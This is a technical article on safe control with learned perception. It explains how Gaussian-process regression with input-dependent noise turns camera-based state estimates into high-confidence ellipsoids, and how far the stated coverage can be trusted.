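# Gaussian-process state estimation with high-confidence sets for safe control

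## The problem: steering by a perception module that cannot be inspected

When a car keeps its lane using a camera and a neural network, the network estimates the car's position in the lane from each image, and the steering acts on that estimate rather than on a direct measurement. Gaussian-process state estimation with high-confidence sets is a method for keeping such a system safe even though its estimates contain errors that no specification describes. Engineers run the perception software at known positions, fit a statistical model called a Gaussian process to the errors, and use the model to turn each later estimate into a set of positions that very probably includes the real one. They then look for a controller that is safe for every position in the set. Sun, Musavi and colleagues (2022) describe the method in *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception*.

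### The car, its state and its readings

*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) describes such a car in detail. LaneNet, a neural network, picks out the lane-marking pixels in the camera image. Further software fits curves to those pixels, projects them into a bird's-eye view and computes two numbers: the car's distance from the lane centre and the angle between car and lane. The steering law adds the angle to arctan(K · distance / speed), where K is a tuning constant, and caps the result at the steering limit. Apart from the image processing, everything in this car is classical control engineering.

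The true state x is the list of quantities that describe the system at a moment. For a car at constant speed on a straight road two are enough: the lateral position p, measured from the lane centre, and the heading θ, measured from the direction of the lane. The control input u is the steering angle. The dynamics ẋ = f(x, u) give the rate at which the state changes, for every state and every input. In continuous time, the bicycle model that Hsieh and colleagues use becomes

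ṗ = v sin(θ + u),  θ̇ = (v/L) sin u,

where v is the speed and L the distance between the axles. Sun and colleagues do not need such a formula. They assume that f is smooth and that a computer can evaluate it, so a neural-network model of a complicated robot would also do.

The controller receives only the perceived state x̂ = s(x). The function s covers the whole chain from road and daylight through the camera to the network's output, and nobody has a formula for it. The perception error e = x − x̂ is the amount to add to the reading to get the true state, though some papers use the opposite sign. If the lateral position always reads 0.4 m too low, the controller steers until the reading is zero and then holds the car 0.4 m off centre, and it cannot detect the mistake from its data.

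The method does require input-output access, meaning that someone must be able to put the system in a chosen state, run the module and record its output. A simulator makes this easy because the program that draws the image also holds the car's exact position. On real hardware, a more accurate instrument has to measure the true state. Hsieh and colleagues suggest GPS for labelling a car's images. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, flew a quadcopter inside a motion-capture system and treated its measurements as the true state. A recorded drive also yields pairs of true states and module outputs, but only at states the car visited, which is a drawback when engineers want more data at particular places. All of this happens offline, and on the road the controller has only x̂.

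### Why textbook sensor noise is the wrong model

Control textbooks usually model a sensor reading as the true value plus random noise that is independent from one moment to the next, averages to zero and has the same spread everywhere. Under that model, averaging repeated readings reduces the error. If single readings are typically off by 0.3 m, the average of a hundred is off by about 3 cm. The Kalman filter, the standard tool for estimating a state from noisy measurements, makes similar assumptions. It presumes Gaussian noise and linear dynamics (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, *PEM*, 2023).

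Learned perception breaks these assumptions in several ways. When Hsieh and colleagues plotted LaneNet's readings against the truth, the average reading differed from the true value, by an amount that varied across the state space. Averaging repeated readings doesn't remove this error, because a parked car in steady light gets practically the same image, and the same wrong answer, each time. One of Sun and colleagues' artificial test cases has the same kind of error. The reported heading is θ̂ = θ + sin(p_x + p_y), where p_x and p_y give the vehicle's position, so it is exact where the two coordinates add up to zero and one radian (57 degrees) too high where they add up to π/2.

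Studies of real driving software also describe errors that don't fit the textbook picture. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) names random jumps, measurement noise and bounded bias as the common and significant errors, and only measurement noise resembles that picture. *EMPERROR* (2024), a generative model of an object detector's mistakes, includes for comparison a single Gaussian that stays the same in every scene, much like a Kalman filter's noise term. Such a Gaussian cannot represent any dependence of the detection error on the object's true state. Piazzoni and colleagues point out that a detector can lose an object and go on missing it, so consecutive errors are not independent.

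A bias that varies with the state is harmless if the controller can subtract it. In the heading example, the vehicle knows its position exactly, so it can compute sin(p_x + p_y) and subtract it. Ambiguity is harder to deal with. For example, once a car has drifted far enough to one side, a lane detector might lock on to the neighbouring lane's markings and report a position near the middle. That reading then has two possible explanations a whole lane apart, and the controller cannot determine from the reading alone which is correct. Sun and colleagues allow for this by letting s map two states to one reading, in which case its inverse returns a set of states.

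Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) address the same problem in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*. LaneNet and the object detector Yolo come without error specifications, and the true state is unavailable at run time, so the researchers compute, for each reading, the set of states that could have produced it under some weather and lighting conditions. They studied 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios in which uncorrected perception had led to safety violations.

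### Invariant sets and the synthesis problem

This method defines safety as never leaving a given set of states. A set is invariant if every trajectory that starts inside it stays inside for all later time. The car can be in its lane now and still be unable to avoid leaving it. If it is just inside the lane boundary and points outward at an angle larger than its maximum steering angle, then in the bicycle model ṗ stays positive for a while whatever the driver does, and the car crosses the line. An invariant set must exclude such states, so it must limit the heading as well as the position.

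Sun and colleagues' synthesis problem is then as follows. Given the dynamics f, the perception function s and a target set S, find a function c from perceived states to control inputs such that S is invariant for

ẋ = f(x, c(s(x))).

The true state x produces a reading s(x), the function c turns the reading into a steering command, and the command moves the true state. The guarantee is about x, but c never receives x. In the lane-keeping test in the CARLA driving simulator, the lane boundaries are at ±3.5, so S is the set of states with |p| < 3.5.

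The function c also maps only the current reading to a command and ignores all earlier ones. This keeps the mathematics simple but discards information that could settle an ambiguity, since a car that was in its own lane a tenth of a second ago has not jumped to the next one. It also means the problem sometimes has no solution. If a car about to cross the left line and a car about to cross the right line can produce the same reading, both get the same steering command, and one of them leaves the lane. When Sun and colleagues' algorithm fails to find a solution, it returns the perceived states that blocked the search, so that engineers can improve the perception module for those states.

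### Gaussian process regression with constant noise

To correct a reading, the controller needs an estimate of the error that goes with it, so the task is to learn a function from readings to errors. Suppose engineers have recorded N pairs of a perceived state x̂ⱼ and an error eⱼ, and consider one component of the error, say the one in lateral position. The simplest model is

eⱼ = r(x̂ⱼ) + wⱼ,

where r is an unknown function and the wⱼ are independent Gaussian noise terms with mean zero and the same variance σₙ² everywhere.

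Most curve-fitting begins by choosing a formula for r with a few adjustable numbers. A Gaussian process (GP) is instead a probability distribution over whole functions. Its defining property is that the values of the function at any finite list of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution. Before any data arrive this distribution is the prior. Its mean is usually zero, meaning that nobody expects the error to lean one way in advance, and the kernel k(a, b) gives the covariance between the function's values at two inputs a and b. The squared-exponential kernel, which Wang (2020) calls the de facto default in *An Intuitive Tutorial to Gaussian Processes Regression*, is

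k(a, b) = σ_f² exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2ℓ²).

The vertical scale σ_f sets how large the errors tend to be. The length scale ℓ sets how quickly the correlation between two errors falls as their readings get further apart. The correlation is about 0.61 at distance ℓ and about 0.01 at 3ℓ. Choosing this kernel means assuming that similar readings have similar errors.

Data turn the prior into a posterior, which is again Gaussian. Write K for the N × N table of kernel values between all pairs of recorded readings, k* for the column of kernel values between a new reading x̂* and the recorded ones, E for the column of recorded errors and I for the identity matrix. The posterior mean and variance of r at x̂* are

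μ(x̂*) = k*ᵀ (K + σₙ² I)⁻¹ E,
σ²(x̂*) = k(x̂*, x̂*) − k*ᵀ (K + σₙ² I)⁻¹ k*.

The mean is a weighted sum of the recorded errors. Readings close to the new one generally count for more, and the inverse matrix adjusts the weights for noise and for redundancy among the readings. The variance is the prior variance minus the part the data explain.

To illustrate the formulas with invented numbers, suppose σ_f is 0.2 m, σₙ is 0.1 m, and there is a single recorded error of 0.15 m. At the same reading, the posterior mean is 0.12 m, slightly below the observation because part of it may be noise, and the standard deviation drops from 0.2 m to 0.09 m. At a reading where the kernel has fallen to half its maximum, the mean is 0.06 m and the standard deviation is 0.18 m. Far from the recorded reading, the mean is zero and the standard deviation returns to 0.2 m.

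Wang points out that E does not appear in the variance formula. With the kernel and noise level fixed, the posterior variance depends on where the samples lie and not on the errors recorded there, so widely scattered errors give the same variance as orderly ones. The recorded errors affect the variance only through the choice of σ_f, ℓ and σₙ. Engineers usually pick the values that make the recorded data most probable, but Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025) warn in *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* that this optimisation has local optima and can give unreliable results. An interval such as μ ± 1.96σ contains r(x̂*) with probability 95 percent if the prior and the noise model are right.

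### Uncertainty that data remove and uncertainty that stays

The posterior variance σ² measures uncertainty about the function r, while the noise variance σₙ² measures how much individual errors vary around r, even when r is known. With the numbers above, recording a hundred errors at one reading reduces the posterior standard deviation to 1 cm. The error of the next reading still varies by about 10 cm, and collecting more samples does not reduce this variation.

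Uncertainty from lack of knowledge is usually called epistemic, and uncertainty from randomness is called aleatoric. "Aleatoric" fits awkwardly here because s is a function, so the same state always gives the same reading. The scatter appears only in the reverse direction, when several true states share one reading. More samples reveal how far apart those states are, but not which one the car is in.

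*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) argues that this kind of noise is often irreducible only within the chosen model, and that a model with more variables can resolve it. For the car, a second sensor or a short memory of past readings would be enough. Some readings also have several explanations while others have only one, so a constant σₙ is too large for some inputs and too small for others. This is why Sun and colleagues let the noise vary with the input.

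More data from the same source also cannot remove all uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) identifies a third category, uncertainty that only data from a different source can remove. For example, no number of samples taken in sunshine will reveal the errors in fog. The GP's posterior variance does not reflect this uncertainty, because the GP's input is the reading, not the image. A reading of "0.2 m left of centre" is the same input in fog as in sunshine, so the variance stays small.

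### From linear systems to Gaussian processes

The idea of treating a learned perception module as a sensor with a measured error bound goes back to *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, by Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019). They assumed known, linear dynamics and learned a map from images to part of the state. They observed that perception errors will not be Gaussian, which removes the usual justification for standard designs built on the Kalman filter. They assumed instead that the error changes no faster than some slope m near each training point. If R is the largest error on the training data and d is the distance from the current state to the nearest training point, the error is at most R + m·d.

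This bound helps only while the system stays near its training data, and perception errors are one of the things that push it away. Let G be the largest distance that one unit of perception error can push the state, and d₀ the distance from the data that the system would reach without any perception error. Then d is at most d₀ + G · error. Putting the two inequalities together gives

error ≤ (R + m·d₀) / (1 − m·G),

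provided that m·G is below one and the system stays within the region where the slope assumption holds. Dean and colleagues build the requirement into the design of the controller. In tests with dashboard images from CARLA, with the vehicle's motion reduced to a simple linear model, standard controllers drifted away from the training data until perception failed, while the robust ones stayed close.

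Later work carried this approach to nonlinear systems. *VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) steers a small wheeled robot from its onboard images, using error bounds that vary with the state and a controller that uses past measurements. Another extension by Dean and co-workers guarantees safety with barrier functions (functions that certify that a set is invariant). Its guarantee requires a known bound on the perception error, as Yun and Azizan (2025) explain in *ATOM-CBF*. Sun and colleagues (2022) learned this bound from samples with a GP, for nonlinear dynamics and an existing deep-learning module.

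In their procedure, engineers sample states, run the perception module at each one, and record its reading alongside the true state. They then fit a GP to the errors. For any reading x̂, the GP's mean and variance define a high-confidence set g(x̂), an ellipsoid of states meant to contain the true state with a stated probability such as 95 percent. An algorithm then trains a controller together with a barrier function, penalising every case in which some state in the ellipsoid would violate the safety condition. Where violations remain, the ellipsoid is usually too large for any single command to be safe for every state in it. The algorithm therefore samples the perception module again near the violations, refits the GP and retrains, repeating these steps until no violations remain or it reaches the allowed number of rounds.

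## Learning the perception error and turning it into a set of states

### Collecting pairs and regressing backwards

Sun and colleagues draw the first states at random from the state space and store a pair (x̂ⱼ, xⱼ) for each, where x̂ⱼ = s(xⱼ). They want as few pairs as possible because each run of the perception module takes a lot of resources.

The controller must estimate the state from a reading, so the regression takes x̂ as input and x as output. Learning s instead would avoid the scatter that appears when regressing from x̂ to x, but the estimator would then have to search at every control step for all the states that s maps to the current reading.

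The starting model is xⱼ = s⁺(x̂ⱼ) + wⱼ, where s⁺ is an approximate inverse of s and wⱼ is noise. Sun and colleagues then split the inverse into the reading plus a correction, s⁺(x̂) = x̂ + r(x̂), which gives

eⱼ = xⱼ − x̂ⱼ = r(x̂ⱼ) + wⱼ.

The perception error should be easier to learn than the state x itself, because the reading is already a noisy copy of the true state. Modelling the error also gives better-behaved estimates where there are no data. A GP with a zero-mean prior returns to zero far from its samples. If it modelled x directly, and the module's reading placed the car 3 m left of centre in an unsampled region, the estimate would be near the lane centre. If it models the error, the estimate falls back to the reading. The prior scale σ_f is also easier to choose, because it describes how wrong the module tends to be rather than how far the car can stray.

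In this procedure, engineers choose the true states, and the module produces a reading for each. They cannot deliberately sample a different state with the same reading, because they don't know in advance which other states produce it. The scatter at a reading also depends on which states they sample. If they take few samples at the lane edge, errors there have little effect on the fitted noise.

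### A noise level for every reading

A lane detector might measure positions correctly up to 1.5 m from the centre but report 1.5 m for every position between 1.5 and 2.5 m. The error at a reading of 1.5 m is then between 0 and 1 m, with a mean of 0.5 m and a standard deviation of 0.29 m if the samples cover that stretch evenly. The error is zero at all other readings.

A GP with constant noise has to fit one standard deviation to both cases. If a tenth of the samples come from the ambiguous stretch, the pooled standard deviation is about 0.09 m. Even if the mean were right, the 95 percent interval at the reading 1.5 m would be 0.5 ± 0.18 m and would miss nearly two thirds of the errors there. The intervals would be needlessly wide everywhere else.

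Sun and colleagues model w as heteroscedastic noise, meaning noise that varies with the input. For each component of the state, w has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of exp(z(x̂)), where z is an unknown function to be learned from data. The exponential keeps the standard deviation positive. The function z measures how far s is from being invertible at a given reading.

The noise is assumed to be Gaussian, but the real errors may not be. Suppose the car is equally often at either of two positions, 2 m apart, when it gets a particular reading. The fitted mean then lies halfway between them with a standard deviation of 1 m, and the interval of ±1.96 m contains both. The interval also contains the midpoint, where the car never is when it gets this reading, so the controller has to be safe at positions that the reading rules out.

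### The posterior formulas, corrected

If the noise levels are known, the constant-noise formulas need only two changes. Write Λ for the diagonal matrix whose entries are the noise variances exp(2z(x̂₁)), …, exp(2z(x̂_N)). It takes the place of σₙ²I, so that a recorded error from a noisy reading pulls on the mean less than one from a clean reading. The variance also gains the noise at the new reading, because the set has to contain the true state and not merely the average state for that reading:

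μ(x̂*) = k*ᵀ (K + Λ)⁻¹ E,
σ²(x̂*) = k(x̂*, x̂*) + exp(2z(x̂*)) − k*ᵀ (K + Λ)⁻¹ k*.

Goldberg, Williams and Bishop (1997), in *Regression with Input-dependent Noise*, give the same result in different notation. Their z is the logarithm of the noise variance, so they write the variance as exp(z), whereas Sun and colleagues write it as exp(2z).

The errors in the 2022 paper probably come from mixing the two conventions. Its expression for σ is the expression for σ², and the noise term in it is exp(ẑ), where ẑ is the fitted z, which is a standard deviation under the paper's definition. The diagonal matrix, printed as K_N, contains ẑ without the exponential.

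A case with one data point shows how much this matters. Take the kernel exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between two readings, a single recorded error of 0.5 at the reading 0, and a noise variance of 0.04 everywhere. For a new reading at 0.5, the kernel value is exp(−0.125) = 0.8825. The correct formulas give

μ = 0.8825 × 0.5 / 1.04 = 0.42,
σ² = 1 + 0.04 − 0.8825² / 1.04 = 0.29,

and so σ = 0.54. Without the noise at the new reading it would be 0.50. In the printed version, the noise variance 0.04 becomes ẑ = ln 0.2 = −1.61, and the matrix to invert is 1 − 1.61 = −0.61. The mean comes out as −0.72 and the supposed standard deviation as 2.48. The only recorded error is positive, yet the formula predicts a large negative error nearby.

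A negative mean like this is easy to notice, but if the noise standard deviation is above one in the chosen units, its logarithm is positive and the printed formula returns plausible but wrong numbers. Reading a variance as a standard deviation is also dangerous when errors are small. A true σ of 0.1 m has a variance of 0.01, so the set would be ten times too narrow. The experiments used GPyTorch, a software library with its own regression routines, so the misprints probably did not affect the results. They would affect anyone who codes the method from the paper.

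### Learning the noise levels

The noise levels are unknown. They can be estimated from the residuals around r, but fitting r well requires knowing which samples are noisy. Goldberg and colleagues put a second GP on the log noise level and sampled from the joint posterior of both functions with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves through possible values and visits them in proportion to their probability. They ran 3,000 iterations on 60 points from a sine curve whose noise standard deviation rose from 0.5 to 1.5, and the sampled noise level followed the true one closely.

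In *Most Likely Heteroscedastic Gaussian Process Regression* (2007), Kersting, Plagemann and colleagues replaced the sampling with a single best guess of the noise levels. Sun and colleagues use this algorithm, which runs as follows for one component of the perception error.

1. Fit an ordinary GP with constant noise to the pairs (x̂ⱼ, eⱼ).
2. At each recorded reading, estimate the noise variance from the gap between the recorded error and the GP's prediction, and take its logarithm.
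3. Fit a second GP to these logarithms, with its own kernel. It gives a smooth noise level at every reading, recorded or not.
4. Refit the first GP, with the noise levels from the second one in Λ.
5. Return to step 2 with the refitted GP, and stop when the estimates no longer change.

Kersting and colleagues call step 2 the most crucial. They draw many artificial errors from the current GP's prediction at x̂ⱼ and average half the squared difference between each draw and the recorded error. Half the squared difference of two independent measurements of the same quantity is a standard estimate of their variance. With many draws the average approaches

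½ (eⱼ − μ(x̂ⱼ))² + ½ σ²(x̂ⱼ),

so half of the estimate comes from the data and half from what the current model already predicts. The logarithm of this is the noise level for Kersting and colleagues, who use the log variance as Goldberg and colleagues do. Halving it gives Sun and colleagues' z.

The second GP improves the error bars much more than the mean. On three synthetic benchmarks, Kersting and colleagues found almost no change in the mean squared error, but the average negative log predictive density, a score that penalises both overconfidence and underconfidence, fell from 1.57 to 1.46, from 1.66 to 1.37 and from 0.78 to 0.35. When they used the method to locate a robot in a corridor with eight rooms from laser range measurements, the method clearly beat a constant-noise GP and did slightly better than the beam model, an established model of such sensors.

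The algorithm did less well on radiation measurements from a German monitoring network, where it classified a local outbreak as noise. The density score improved from 6.84 to 4.21, but the mean squared error more than doubled, from 24.7 to 58.3. Similarly, if a perception module has a strong bias in one small region, the GP might widen the set there instead of moving its centre. The wider set may still contain the true state, but the controller would have to handle uncertainty that a better fit would remove.

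### Biases in the noise estimate

The algorithm is not guaranteed to improve with each round, and Kersting and colleagues occasionally saw it oscillate, though only once the estimates were reasonably accurate. A bigger concern is that the estimate in step 2 is biased in most cases, as Zhang and Ni (2020) showed in *Improved most likely Heteroscedastic Gaussian process regression via Bayesian residual moment estimator*.

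One source of bias is that the second GP follows the average of the logarithms, which is lower than the logarithm of the average. If r were known exactly, the noise were Gaussian and constant, and the second GP averaged perfectly, the rounds would settle at a noise standard deviation about 19 percent too small. An interval meant to hold 95 percent of the errors would then hold about 89 percent. Zhang and Ni's replacement computes an approximately unbiased estimate of the noise from the residuals and fits each of the two GPs only once. It was more accurate, more stable and faster than the original on four benchmarks.

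Other recent methods fit the second GP, or another smoother, directly to the logarithm of the squared residual. Potter, Moran and colleagues (2026) give the correction this requires in *Scalable Heteroskedastic Gaussian Process Models for Large Inhomogeneous Datasets*. If the mean is right, the squared residual equals the noise variance times the square of a standard Gaussian variable. The logarithm of that square averages −1.27, so the method must add 1.27 to every log squared residual. Without the correction, the estimated noise standard deviation is about half the true one.

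A squared residual close to zero causes a different problem, because its logarithm is a large negative number that can pull the fit down. Potter and colleagues therefore add a small fraction of the current predictive variance to the squared residual before taking the logarithm.

Residuals also look too small when the GP has already seen the point in question. In the one-point example above, the fitted mean at the recorded reading is 0.48, which leaves a residual of 0.02. A GP that had not seen the point would predict zero and leave a residual of 0.5. Bloor, Mowbray and colleagues (2026), in *Heteroscedastic Gaussian Process Q-learning for Sample-Efficient Experimentation*, therefore use leave-one-out residuals, the difference between each observation and the prediction of a GP fitted to all the others. Refitting N times is unnecessary. Write A = (K + Λ)⁻¹. A formula they take from the standard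 textbook, Rasmussen and Williams (2006), *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, gives

residual at x̂ⱼ = [A E]ⱼ / Aⱼⱼ,  its predicted variance = 1 / Aⱼⱼ.

After smoothing the log squared residuals and correcting for the 1.27, Bloor and colleagues subtract the variance due to the GP's uncertainty about r, which leaves the noise variance. Skipping this subtraction would count that uncertainty twice, because σ² already includes a term for it.

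### What newer theory adds

The formulas for μ and σ² treat the fitted noise levels as if they were the true ones. Ito (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Heteroscedastic Gaussian Processes with Posterior Distributions*, worked out what happens when the noise levels stay uncertain. For any fixed set of noise levels the posterior of r is Gaussian. The exact posterior is an average of these Gaussians over all the noise levels that the data allow, and that average is generally not Gaussian. Its mean is

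k*ᵀ ⟨(K + Λ)⁻¹⟩ E,

where the angle brackets denote the average. Its variance has two parts, the average of the individual variances and the variance of the individual means. Sun and colleagues' estimator leaves out the second part and replaces the first with a value at a single guess.

Relying on a single guess of the noise level can make the interval too narrow. Suppose the mean is known and the data leave two noise levels equally likely, 10 cm and 30 cm. A guess midway between them on the log scale is 17 cm, which gives an interval of ±34 cm. That interval contains nearly all the errors if the noise is 10 cm but only 74 percent if it is 30 cm, for an average of 87 percent. Potter and colleagues warn that their own method's intervals may also understate the total uncertainty.

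Ito also derived the exact probability that r lies below any given value, which allows intervals to be built without assuming a Gaussian shape. The printed theorem needs the same care as Sun and colleagues' formulas, because its denominator contains a variance where the proof correctly has a standard deviation. Ito's result covers only r, so the state set must also account for the noise at the new reading. Computing the averages requires random sampling of noise levels, and Ito's way of choosing the samples requires at least two observations at every input. A simulated chemical plant might supply them, but a deterministic perception module cannot produce two different errors for the same reading on request.

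The lack of repeats also makes the model harder to fit. With a single sample at each reading, a bump in the errors could be a feature of r or a patch of high noise, and there may not be enough data to tell which. Potter and colleagues tried to fit two coupled GPs to such data, using a fast approximation that conditions each point on a few neighbours. The noise function was hard to estimate and reacted too strongly to small local fluctuations, so they replaced the second GP with a stiffer smoother. For perception data, a long length scale in the kernel of z serves the same purpose, though it blurs real jumps in the noise, like the one at 1.5 m in the lane detector above.

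Bloor and colleagues proved a uniform error bound, which holds at all inputs in a region at once with a stated probability. Their GP learns the long-run value of actions in laboratory experiments, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to perception, but two of its conditions are useful here. The kernel must be fixed, and each observation must get its noise variance before its outcome is known. The proof doesn't cover re-estimating the variances from the same data, as both their own algorithm and Kersting and colleagues' do. An engineer could come closer to meeting these conditions by estimating the kernel and the noise from one batch of samples and then fitting r to a fresh batch. This requires extra runs of the perception module, and the number of samples needed before the bound applies grows at least exponentially with the number of input dimensions.

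### From a Gaussian to an ellipsoid

For each new reading, the fitted Gaussian process gives a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ for each component i of the error. Sun and colleagues treat the components as independent Gaussians. The true state is then Gaussian with mean x̂ + μ, and its surfaces of equal probability density are ellipsoids aligned with the coordinate axes.

To find the right size, divide the distance from the centre by the standard deviation in each component, square the results and add them up:

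D² = Σᵢ ((xᵢ − x̂ᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ)².

For n independent components, D² follows the chi-square distribution with n degrees of freedom. Let q be the p-quantile of this distribution, so that D² ≤ q with probability p. The high-confidence set g(x̂) contains every state with D² ≤ q. It is an ellipsoid with a semi-axis of length √q · σᵢ in component i. The experiments use p = 0.95. The 2022 paper writes this probability as δ, which many other papers use for the probability of failure.

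In the one-point example, the set is an interval with centre 0.5 + 0.42 = 0.92 and half-width 1.96 × 0.54 = 1.06. For a car, suppose the reading is 0.80 m and 0.05 radians, the predicted errors are 0.30 m and −0.02 radians, and the standard deviations are 0.20 m and 0.03 radians. The set is then an ellipse centred at 1.10 m and 0.03 radians, with semi-axes of 0.49 m and 0.073 radians.

The familiar multiplier of 1.96 applies only to one component. The multiplier has to grow with the number of components, because each one adds another way to be far from the centre.

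| Uncertain components | Ellipsoid multiplier √q at 95% | Probability inside if 1.96 is used instead | Box multiplier at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 95% | 1.96 |
| 2 | 2.45 | 85% | 2.24 |
| 4 | 3.08 | 57% | 2.50 |

These probabilities follow from the model. Whether real errors respect them has to be checked on fresh data.

### Choosing the kernel, the shape and the components

**Kernels.** The squared-exponential kernel assumes that r is extremely smooth, but a perception module's output can change abruptly when it switches to a different lane marking. The Matérn-5/2 kernel, which Bloor and colleagues use, allows rougher functions. Its correlation is 0.52 at a distance of one length scale and 0.03 at three, compared with 0.61 and 0.01 for the squared-exponential kernel. In their robot experiment, Kersting and colleagues used a Matérn kernel for the main function and a squared-exponential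 kernel for the noise. Neither kernel can represent a true jump. On a step function with little noise, Kersting and colleagues' method raised the estimated noise near the step, which at least made the prediction less confident where it was wrong.

The inputs also have different units, and a distance that adds metres to radians has no clear meaning. Giving each input its own length scale solves this. If an input has no influence on the error, fitting can make its length scale very long, so that the input barely affects the prediction.

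Sun and colleagues set the prior mean of z to zero, so far from the data the noise standard deviation returns to exp(0) = 1 in the units of the data. That is 1 m for a position in metres, 1 cm for a position in centimetres, and 57 degrees for a heading in radians. Goldberg and colleagues point out that an offset to this mean is easy to add, and *Fully Bayesian Sequential Design for Heteroscedastic Stochastic Simulations* (2025) treats the average log noise variance as a separate parameter. Rescaling the errors to a typical size of one before the fit has a similar effect.

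**Independent components.** Fitting each component separately is simple, but the errors in one reading often have a common cause. The lane detector computes distance and angle from the same fitted curves, so a bad curve distorts both. Sun and colleagues' cart-pole benchmark, in which a cart balances a pole, is an extreme example. The velocity reading is too high by sin(2p + 4θ) and the angular-velocity reading by cos(2p + 4θ), where p is the cart's position and θ is the pole's angle. The squares of these errors always sum to one, so every possible pair of errors lies on a circle. Two separate GPs cannot represent this dependence, and until they have enough data, their ellipse also covers the inside of the circle.

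Ignoring the correlation between errors has a moderate effect on coverage in two dimensions. If the two errors are Gaussian and almost perfectly correlated, an ellipse designed to contain 95 percent of them under the assumption of independence contains about 92 percent. The effect on area is greater, since at a correlation of 0.9 a tilted ellipse with the correct covariance would have less than half the area. Fitting the tilt requires a GP with several dependent outputs, or at least an estimate of the correlation between residuals.

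The confidence set can be a box instead of an ellipsoid, with a separate interval for each component of the error. For 95 percent confidence overall, we can divide the 5 percent failure probability equally among the components. With two components, each interval needs 97.5 percent confidence and extends 2.24 standard deviations on either side of the mean. This works without assuming that the errors are independent, because the probability that at least one interval fails is never more than the sum of the individual failure probabilities. It does require each interval to have its stated coverage.

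For independent errors, the ellipsoid is about 6 percent smaller than the box in two dimensions and 28 percent smaller in four. But the box is narrower along each coordinate axis, with a half-width of 2.50σ in four dimensions, compared with 3.08σ for the ellipsoid. The box can therefore be less restrictive if the safety condition depends mainly on one component, such as the distance to the lane boundary. However, the controller also has to handle the box's corners, where all components take their worst values at once.

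Some sensors measure parts of the state with practically no error. In Sun and colleagues' Dubins vehicle test case, which has a sinusoidal heading error, the errors in the two position coordinates and the speed are always zero, so these components need no GP. Including them in D² would mean dividing by a standard deviation of zero. With only the heading uncertain, the set is a line segment in the heading direction, and the correct multiplier is 1.96. Counting all four components would give 3.08 and make the segment 57 percent longer than necessary. The cart-pole has two uncertain components, so its multiplier is 2.45.

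The GP should still take the exactly known state components as inputs, because the perception error can depend on them. The position readings determine the Dubins vehicle's heading error, and the cart-pole errors depend only on p and θ, which the controller knows. So in both benchmarks r accounts for the whole error and the true noise is zero. Only the lane-keeping benchmark, which uses a real neural network, can test whether the second GP describes the scatter properly.

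A model built on logarithms also handles zero noise poorly, because z would have to go to minus infinity. Bloor and colleagues prevent this by adding a small fixed floor to the noise variance. *Gaussian Process Regression with Heteroscedastic or Non-Gaussian Residuals* (2012) instead models the noise standard deviation as the absolute value of a GP-distributed variable. This standard deviation can be exactly zero, and it is less likely than an exponential to be extremely large.

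## Checking whether the stated confidence holds

### What "95 percent" can mean

The stated confidence of a high-confidence set, usually 95 percent, can refer to three different claims, some more useful for safety than others.

The posterior probability from the GP formulas is correct only if the error function r is a random draw from the GP prior and the noise model is correct. But a perception module is a fixed program, not a random draw from a prior. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, argue that robust control instead needs a probability that treats the unknown function as fixed and only the data as random.

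A stated confidence of 95 percent can also describe average coverage, meaning that 95 percent of the sets contain the true state when states are drawn at random from some distribution. This claim can hold even if the prior is wrong, and engineers can test it by counting how many sets contain the true state. But it holds only for that distribution of states.

Coverage at every state means that x lies in g(s(x)) for every state x in the region of interest. A safety proof needs this because the system may visit any of those states. Under fixed conditions, the module always returns the same reading at a given state, and the fitted GP always returns the same set for that reading, so the set contains x either every time or never, rather than 95 percent of the time. The only randomness is in the training data, which may produce a good fit or a bad one.

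### A reading with two explanations

Suppose a lane detector gives the same reading at the lateral positions +1 m and −1 m, and 99 percent of the training states with this reading are at +1 m. These positions have a mean of 0.98 m and a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.98²) = 0.20 m. A GP that learns both numbers perfectly returns the interval 0.98 ± 0.39 m, or 0.59 to 1.37 m.

On average, this interval contains the true position 99 percent of the time, which is above its stated confidence. But it never contains a true position of −1 m, which the fitted Gaussian places ten standard deviations from the mean. More samples in the same proportions do not help, because the interval has already converged. Another image from the same place does not help either.

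The result also depends on how engineers sampled the training states, even with the same perception module. If they had sampled the two positions equally often, the interval would contain both, as in the similar example in the previous section. It reaches −1 m only if at least 21 percent of the samples with this reading come from that position. Average coverage can also fall sharply when the mix of states changes. If the car in service is at −1 m half the times it gets this reading, the interval fitted to the 99:1 data contains the true position only half the time.

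### The assumption behind uniform error bounds

Uncertainty about r accounts for part of the gap between average coverage and coverage everywhere. Even if the interval at each reading has a 95 percent chance of containing r, at least one interval may miss it almost every time. With 100 independent intervals like this, the chance that all of them contain r is 0.6 percent.

Neighbouring values of r are correlated, so the real effect is milder but still large. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, examined the common practice of using a band of two posterior standard deviations either side of the mean. They generated 100 random functions and fitted a GP to 10,000 noisy data sets from each. On average, the function left the band at one or more points in 27 percent of the fits, and the rate varied greatly between functions.

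A uniform error bound is a width η(x̂) that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training data, satisfies

|r(x̂) − μ(x̂)| ≤ η(x̂) for all readings x̂ at once.

Data alone cannot justify such a bound, because r could take any value between the samples. The usual extra assumption is that r lies in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space and has a norm of at most B. This space consists of weighted sums of kernel functions, c₁k(·, a₁) + c₂k(·, a₂) + …, and their limits. The squared norm of such a sum is Σᵢⱼ cᵢcⱼk(aᵢ, aⱼ).

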